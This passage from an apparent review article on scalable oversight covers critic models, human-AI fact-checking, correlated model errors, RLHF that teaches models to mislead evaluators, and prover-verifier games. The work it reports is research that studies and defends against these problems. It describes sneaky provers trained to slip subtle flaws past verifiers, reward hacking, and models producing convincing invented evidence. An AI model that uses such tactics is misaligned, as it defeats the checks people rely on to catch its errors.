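| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
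| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges, although the gain for the Qwen3.5-35B judge fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for the last two judges were not statistically significant. With a critic present, those two checked less for themselves and, in Elasky and colleagues' terms, treated its message as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

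One programming problem shows what verification involves. The task is to build a tree (a branching structure) of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total, s. A subtree is a point together with everything below it. The solver's program rejected s only if it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For example, a tree of three points has a total of at least 5, because the top point's subtree contains all three points and the other two subtrees contain at least one each.

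*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) summarizes an exchange in which the judge first accepted a program after testing it on the examples supplied with the problem. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum and gave a test case that the program would fail. The judge derived the minimum itself, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected it.

In another problem, the program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic correctly flagged the error. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table of checks that listed zero as a special case the program handled, but the program contained no such case. The judge confidently dismissed an objection that it could have confirmed by following a few lines of code.

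Critics also helped only when they were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The gpt-oss critic and the smaller Qwen critic had no meaningful advantage over their judges. The lack of an advantage and the lack of checking occurred in the same two of the five model pairs, so the study can't show which mattered more. Critique models are built on the assumption that checking is easier than solving, but that isn't enough to make critiques helpful. All the solvers were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those whose critiques did not help.

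Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the three judges that had benefited gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For a single review, they therefore recommend giving the judge one independent critique. They also advise developers to check beforehand, on examples with known answers, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims.

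### Sources in place of explanations

One way to encourage people to verify answers is to give them the source material and let them draw their own conclusions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. In one article, giving predators food had cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. The false answer for that article was that feeding had raised breeding success by 35%. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

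Participants received the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. Both shorter forms saved time. With the three paragraphs, people judged the answers about as accurately as with the full article. With the explanation, they accepted more answers and missed more errors. Preliminary evidence indicated that this problem was worse for complex answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be best for those.

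The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were closer to a defence than a critique. A critic that looks for faults might not have the same effect. But many AI products explain their own answers, and the study suggests these explanations can make errors harder to notice.

People can still benefit from a helper that offers verdicts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing lawsuits in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Participants sometimes followed incorrect AI recommendations on points they would otherwise have judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than incorrect ones reduced it.

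### Dividing cases by confidence

Another remedy is to ask people to judge only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence on each sentence and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

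The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested several ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. This table gives the percentage of correct judgements when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

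| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | About the same as without help | About the same as without help |

Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong to cancel the benefit. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement. Arguments for both sides avoided over-reliance, perhaps because people ignored them, as they were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

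In a further round, people shown search results and quotations reached 84.5% accuracy by majority vote on the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the method might do somewhat worse on new material.

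The right kind of help can change quickly as people gain practice. In a later round with more practised participants, individuals scored 82.7% on the full set without help. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Dividing the cases still helped, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

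The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Even in this study, the published percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences it was uncertain about. It was confident about the other 125 or so, so nobody reviewed them. Perfect human judgements on the uncertain sentences would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

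### When the critic and the answering model make the same mistakes

A critic can also be confidently wrong about the same things as the model it reviews. The share of answers whose errors get past the critic is:

P(answer is wrong) × P(critic misses the error, given that the answer is wrong)

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. If the critic misses 20% of errors, 2% of all answers are wrong and go unchallenged. If the critic learned the same misconceptions as the answering model and misses 80% of that model's errors, that rises to 8%. The critic might still catch 80% of errors in a test that uses errors from other sources.

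Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A critic from another developer should therefore catch more errors than a copy of the answering model, but the advantage may shrink as both models improve.

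More recent evidence suggests that changing the type of AI judge is not enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models score work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort settings. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who supplied the reference scores sometimes disagreed with each other.

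Shared preferences can cause similar problems. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI, but a Qwen model acting as judge strongly preferred the AI reviews. It rated the human reviews 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 for overall usefulness on the Elo scale, which is based on pairwise comparisons. A critic with this preference would probably be too lenient on the polished AI writing that people need help to assess.

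Elasky and colleagues' critics, which were copies of the solvers, were also too lenient. Most of their mistakes were approving wrong solutions, and they seldom invented objections to correct ones. A reviewer should therefore treat a copy's approval as much weaker evidence than a specific objection, which the reviewer can at least check.

### When assisted ratings become training data

Reviewers who read the same critique can all make the same mistake, and Saunders and colleagues warned that more data does not correct shared mistakes. Suppose each rating is off by about one point because of the individual rater and by another half point because everyone read the same misleading critique. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the individual error to about a tenth of a point but leaves the half point unchanged. A model trained on these ratings will learn whatever the critique led reviewers to reward.

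*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but closer ratings are what one would expect if reviewers anchor on a shared text. A developer might mistake this agreement for reliability.

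*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training on imperfect approval can make errors harder to spot. The researchers trained models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often people approved incorrect work.

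| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but their wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human reviewers wrote. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often.

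However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the experiment's code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models had not seen the stories at all. The reward models could therefore judge only how convincing an argument sounded, and the answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

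Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original figures show how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The 2024 results are better evidence of what can happen when the people or models giving the reward lack the information to judge correctness.

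A critic could supply some of that information. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the three judges that benefited had rates of approving incorrect solutions that were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. But the researchers did not train a model on the resulting verdicts, and a critic that works well at first may stop working once the answering model learns what gets past it.

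*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. When shown only an answer and a critique, a weaker judge gave much less reliable verdicts than a stronger one. Letting the answering model reply to the critique partly made up for this, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that such replies made no difference to one-off verdicts, but warned that they might still matter in training.

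## Training a model to write answers that are easy to check

Prover-verifier games exploit a model's tendency to learn whatever answers its judge will accept. Developers train a model to fool the judge, retrain the judge on the answers that fooled it, and repeat. They hope to produce a judge that is hard to fool and a model whose correct answers the judge can recognise.

### Interactive proofs

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trustworthy verifier that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Because soundness covers every possible prover, the verifier doesn't need to rely on the prover being honest.

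Researchers usually design the verifier's procedure by hand. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether neural networks could learn one. In their game, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question after reading a message from the prover. Each network is trained to make its own loss as small as possible:

verifier's loss = −log P(verifier gives the correct answer)

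prover's loss = −log P(verifier answers "yes")

Both networks are rewarded for the same outcome when the correct answer is "yes", but the prover is rewarded for misleading the verifier when the answer is "no". The verifier can therefore rely on the prover's message only to the extent that it can check it.

### Why the verifier should move first

In this game, a network "moves" by fixing its strategy. The order matters because whichever network moves second can choose the best response to the other's strategy.

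Suppose the question is whether a hidden bit is 1. The prover sees the bit and must either report it truthfully or send a blank message. The verifier sees only the message.

If the prover moves first and commits to reporting the bit, the verifier will always answer correctly. It will never answer "yes" when the bit is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover instead commits to sending blank messages, the verifier can only guess. It answers "yes" half the time, and the prover's loss is 1 (using base-2 logarithms). The prover therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of overwhelming the truth with disinformation.

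If the verifier moves first, it can commit to answering "yes" only when the prover reports a 1. The prover's best response is then to report a 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier is always right.

This arrangement is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses the strategy that works best for it, given that the follower will make its best response. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The verifier must commit to its strategy before it sees the question, because otherwise it could commit to giving the correct answer and ignore the prover.

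Letting both networks move at the same time is less reliable. A complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but there may also be an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message. The prover then gains nothing by sending useful messages, so the verifier gains nothing by starting to read them.

### Testing a verifier after training

Anil and colleagues tried the game on small images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could inspect only part of the image, so it used the prover's message to decide where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier inspected that patch and rejected it.

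The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training without checking the claims, by learning a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happened to differ between true and false claims. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and continued training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that would fool it.

The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and about 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables label these rejection rates "precision", but the captions call them "specificity", the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

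These are best-case results, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The experiment shows that two networks can learn a robust way of checking claims, but not that they usually will.

### The game for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics, where the prover has to choose an answer and write out a solution. Their definitions use the following quantities:

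- x is a problem with a known answer.
- z is a written solution that ends in a final answer.
- c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- v(x, z) is the verifier's score for the solution, from 0 to 1.
- h(x) and s(x) are the solutions that the prover writes in its helpful and sneaky roles.

One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw out.

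Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to give each solution full marks:

c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x

Soundness requires the verifier to give no credit to any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write:

if c(x, s′(x)) = 0, then v(x, s′(x)) = 0, for every x and every such prover s′

Both definitions count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct, so the verifier is rewarded for accepting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. That suits a reader who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, but not one who will reuse the reasoning.

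The verifier's reward is:

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. The reward gives equal weight to judging helpful solutions and sneaky ones accurately.

The prover's reward is:

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The function r takes the verifier's score and a number that is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The theory allows any r that meets two conditions:

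r(a, 1) > r(b, 0) for all scores a and b

r(a, 1) > r(b, 1) whenever a > b

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

### What the theorem proves

In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues assume that a prover can be any function that assigns a solution to each problem. Under this assumption, they prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they and some sneaky prover form an equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

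To prove this, suppose that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound. The helpful prover earns the highest reward, because all its solutions are correct and get full marks. The sneaky prover cannot improve its reward either, because its role is to write wrong solutions and every wrong solution scores 0. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot improve by changing. The three are therefore in equilibrium.

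The proof of the other direction starts from an equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be zero, because otherwise the verifier could lower it by scoring every solution correctly. The helpful prover must answer every problem correctly, because otherwise it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. Its solutions must also get full marks, or the verifier's loss would not be zero, so completeness holds.

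Now suppose the verifier scores some wrong solution above 0. The sneaky prover cannot already be using such a solution, because the verifier's loss would then be above zero. The prover could therefore earn more by switching to one, which is impossible at an equilibrium, so soundness must hold too.

The proof assumes an unlimited choice of provers, so the sneaky prover will find a wrong solution that fools the verifier if one exists. A real model finds only the solutions its training leads it to, so a verifier may appear sound because the prover hasn't found a wrong solution that fools it.

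The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, so it cannot show that a small verifier is capable enough to do so. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't match the theorem's assumptions and that training may not find an equilibrium.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people will find the solutions legible. A verifier that can solve every problem by itself and a helpful prover that writes only the final answer would be complete and sound, but a reader would have no reasoning to check. If the game makes solutions clearer, it is probably because the verifier is too weak to solve the problems by itself and needs the written steps.

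### The training procedure

Kirchner and colleagues used a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems and added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. The prover and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with a little extra training on mathematical text. The procedure is:

1. Split the problems into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier.
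2. Have the initial prover write solutions to the verifier's problems, and label each solution by checking its final answer.
3. Train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
4. Train a fresh copy of the initial prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, giving it the helpful role half the time and the sneaky role half the time.
5. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's correct ones.
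6. Have the new prover write solutions to the verifier's problems, add them to the pool, and return to step 3.

Only the pool of solutions carries over from one round to the next. Each earlier prover contributes an equal share of the pool, and the total number of solutions per problem stays the same.

In practice, the verifier learns from comparisons, and its scores, written V, are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Training makes it assign a high probability to the correct solution in a pair being the better one:

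P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(correct) − V(incorrect)))

If the correct solution scores 1.5 and the incorrect one −0.5, the difference is 2 and the probability is 88%. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred near zero.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains why repeating the process helps. The sneaky prover easily convinces the first verifier with wrong solutions. The next verifier trains on those solutions, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another. Training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer produce a convincing wrong solution.

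In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is correct, so a checker has to compare the solution with the question to notice that the prover multiplied Aliya's age by the wrong number.

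Kirchner and colleagues found the same tendency more generally when they had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, but the worst portion of each solution still got a very low rating, which meant the errors had become confined to a smaller part of the text. They suggest that a sneaky prover could supply flawed answers for training critics, which would replace some of the manual tampering that McAleese and colleagues used.

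Some of the errors that fooled the small verifier are still obvious to a person. In one high-scoring solution from late in round 3, the prover counts the days from November to February as if November had 11 days.

### How the reward works

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. A solution that scores above the batch's average is rewarded by the difference if it fits the role, and penalized by the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets a reward of −1.

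Suppose the prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, which gives these rewards:

| Solution | Score | Centred score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, solution C, which is correct but unconvincing, earns less than solution B, which is wrong but mildly convincing. This breaks the theorem's condition that solutions that fit their role always earn more than solutions that don't. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose a rule that puts convincing the verifier ahead of fitting the role, because it made training work better.

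The reward still discourages a helpful prover from making convincing mistakes. If solution B had a centred score of 1.2 instead of 0.5, it would earn −1.2, less than any solution the verifier rated unconvincing.

A second reward, correctness-gated convincingness, follows the theorem more closely. A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty of −2. Solutions A to D would earn 2, −2, 0 and −2 in the helpful role, and −2, 1, −2 and −1 in the sneaky role. As long as all scores are above −2, this reward meets both of the theorem's conditions.

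Training nevertheless went worse with this reward. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to learn to make them convincing. If the verifiers had been improving, the sneaky prover should have needed more training in each round to fool them, but the amount it needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

### When the two roles write in different styles

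Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the second reward failed because the two roles developed different writing styles, which is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues worried about. If the helpful prover numbers its steps and the sneaky prover writes long paragraphs, most numbered solutions in the pool are correct and most long paragraphs are wrong, so a verifier can score well by looking at the layout. It learns nothing about mathematical errors, and the next sneaky prover can fool it by numbering its steps.

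Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured its success by the probability that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the main reward, this probability came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the second reward, the two kinds of solution remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

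This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the rewards also differ in other ways and the researchers may not have found the best settings for the second reward. The test takes little compute, so a developer could run it in every round. If a very small model can identify the role from a solution's style, the verifier probably can too.

A third version avoided the problem by removing the roles. It rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained this prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its correct and incorrect solutions to the next verifier's training data. The verifiers generally became harder for this kind of prover to fool, but only sometimes harder for provers trained with the other two rewards. An early trial with people gave no clear sign that the solutions became more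 legible.

### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues compared verifiers by how much computation had gone into their pre-training, relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became inaccurate and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The sneaky prover found it harder to fool the verifier over successive rounds |
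| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly states that it will define "useful notations", switches from years to dollars, and gives the answer as 385. A verifier that weak may not be able to check even a clear solution, so the prover would gain nothing by writing one.

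The researchers suspect that a verifier as large as the prover fails because the prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Another possibility is that the verifier can solve the problems on its own and has little need for clear steps.

Neither explanation is established. Kirchner and colleagues tuned an important setting, the mixture of old and new solutions in the pool, only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. They say the other verifiers might have worked with better settings. The human evidence on the equal-sized verifier also comes from a pilot study that they consider potentially flawed. The ratio of one thousandth worked in one experiment, and other models or subjects may need a different one.

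Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked verifiers from each round with new provers trained only to be sneaky, using each of the three rewards in turn. After the initial round, no attack beat the verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. The verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that these three kinds of attack are far from all the possible ones, so the results show that verifiers became more resistant but fall well short of establishing soundness.

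Developers may face a trade-off, because a stronger verifier resists deception better but may put less pressure on the prover to write clearly. The main human study can't show where the best balance lies, because all the solutions it tested came from training with one size of verifier.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) repeated the game with small open models, using Llama-2-7b as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Training was too slow until they rescaled the verifier's scores and told the sneaky prover the correct answer, so it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

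Kim and Lee object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness because it requires the prover to solve every problem. A model may fail on some hard problems and still write checkable solutions to the rest. Under Kim and Lee's definition, the prover may sometimes be wrong, but the verifier must give full marks to all of the prover's correct answers.

This lets Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. They first train a solver purely for accuracy, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar to avoid losing accuracy. Kim and Lee prove a corresponding theorem, which states that the equilibria are exactly those where the translator keeps the solver's answers and the completeness and soundness conditions hold.

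The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so under the reward in the theorem, it would earn more for making a wrong answer more convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that when the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score loses reward in proportion to how convincing it is.

They did not test the translations with people, and their published example suggests that the translations may not be easier for people to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver's original solution calculates 126 for today and then adds 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gives the figures for the two days and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps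 but gives the wrong answer, 126.

Kim and Lee describe the trained translator's version as much shorter and more direct. But in this case, training for a small verifier removed the step that a person would most want to see. A reader who wants to know which version is right has to go back to the question and do the missing sum, which the original solution included.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

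In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier reads one solution and scores it. In many interactive proofs, the verifier also asks the prover questions. With a single message from the prover, a verifier can check problems in NP, the class for which a short proof is enough. If it can also ask questions, it can in principle check every problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and is generally thought to be much larger.

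Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained prover and verifier models to exchange messages. One task was to decide whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. The verifier can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which it could not do if only the prover sent messages.

They also tested language models on Python programs, some of which contained a subtle bug that GPT-4o mini had inserted. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that conversed with one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone, a larger improvement than any other arrangement they tried produced.

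This advantage may come partly from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs, and its accuracy rose considerably when Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to correct this. The change made little difference to the average accuracy of the conversational methods.

A person could also play the verifier, but people make mistakes even when they know what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes these mistakes in its theory. The person makes a series of small checks on one claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. For instance, an organiser could check a conference schedule by repeatedly picking a requirement at random and comparing it with the records.

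More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check, allowing for human error, and a true claim has a 98% chance. With five checks, about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones pass them all. With ten, about 0.1% and 82% do.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort can't. This works only if the small checks are easier by enough to offset the reduced effort spent on each. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass each check. Picking a schedule requirement at random provides such a limit, but asking a model to clarify its argument does not. The simulations used a second language model in place of a person, so they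 cannot show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

Other recent work treats human judgement as a scarce resource for the verifier to consult. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. If one wrong judgement could change the overall verdict, there is no safe shortcut. The paper therefore considers tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong.

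For these tasks, a prover can supply all the judgements and the verifier can ask a person to check a random sample. Suppose the result can change only if more than 5% of the judgements are wrong. If the prover's result is false, at least that many of its judgements must be wrong, so the chance that a sample of 60 misses them all is at most about:

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

The prover must not be able to change its judgements after learning which ones the verifier will check. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this by saving the prover's state once it has settled on its judgements. The verifier asks about one judgement, restores the saved state, and asks about the next. The prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. The method fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

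In a demonstration, Guan and colleagues used a simple image classifier in place of the human judge. The largest computation called the classifier about 67 million times, and the verifier checked the result with about 76 calls. Excluding a one-time setup, the verifier was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation made about seven million calls or more.

Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' trained verifier, this protocol has a proven limit on how often it accepts a false result, even from a prover with unlimited computing power. But someone must first express the task as a precise computation that tolerates a few wrong judgements. A contract might be suitable if the verdict depends on the overall quality of its passages, but not if a single bad clause would make the whole contract unacceptable.

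## How well people can check the resulting answers

Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover to satisfy a small verifier. To test whether people would also find its solutions easier to check, they had reviewers judge solutions from three sources: the prover after each round of the game, the same model before any of this training, and a version trained only to get the right answer.

### Rewarding only the right answer

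In the correctness-only version, a program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one. The model became very accurate, but its writing got worse. It started solving each problem several ways within one solution, which made the solutions longer. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were reaching the maximum length.

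Reviewers could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were noticeably less accurate and slower when checking the correctness-only model's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues show these results in graphs without stating the percentages. Reviewers' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

The length of the solutions may explain part of the decline. Reviewers had 45 seconds per solution, and someone given three solutions to one problem may not finish reading. More time would have helped with the length, but probably not with the unintelligible text.

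Newer models have similar problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make a model's reasoning verifiable. In user studies from *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as harder to interpret than summaries or explanations of it. These ratings don't show whether people would have missed more errors in the raw reasoning.

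### The main human study

In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 each. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Kirchner and colleagues assigned them at random and gave each person a balance of right and wrong solutions from every source.

Reviewers could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Their pay did not depend on whether their verdicts were right, and they received no feedback on their performance. Each reviewer worked for at most four hours, to limit the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers excluded four reviewers who did no better than chance.

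One sample task is to find the total weight of a container that holds a pink frog and four other animals. The solution correctly gives 260 pounds, but it includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad". It then adds the weights one at a time in a long chain of equals signs. Reviewers were instructed to be lenient about language and warned that they might not have time to read everything.

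With each round of training, reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible.

Training did not make the model more legible than the starting model. Each round begins with a fresh copy of the starting model, so if legibility improved over the rounds but only ended level with that model, the first round must have made the writing harder to check. Later rounds, with better verifiers, avoided this damage. The starting model set a high standard because it had learned from mathematics written by people.

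The comparison with the correctness-only model is less straightforward. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training that model earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, and say they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A fairer test would compare two models of equal accuracy. But later rounds lasted longer because the sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed, so a short training run can't explain the improvement between rounds.

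In each round, the researchers also dropped about a third of the problems, because the model's 128 attempts at each were either all right or all wrong and they wanted reviewers to see a balanced set. The results therefore apply to problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They may not carry over to everyday use, where most answers might be right and readers have less reason to stay alert.

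### Solutions written to deceive

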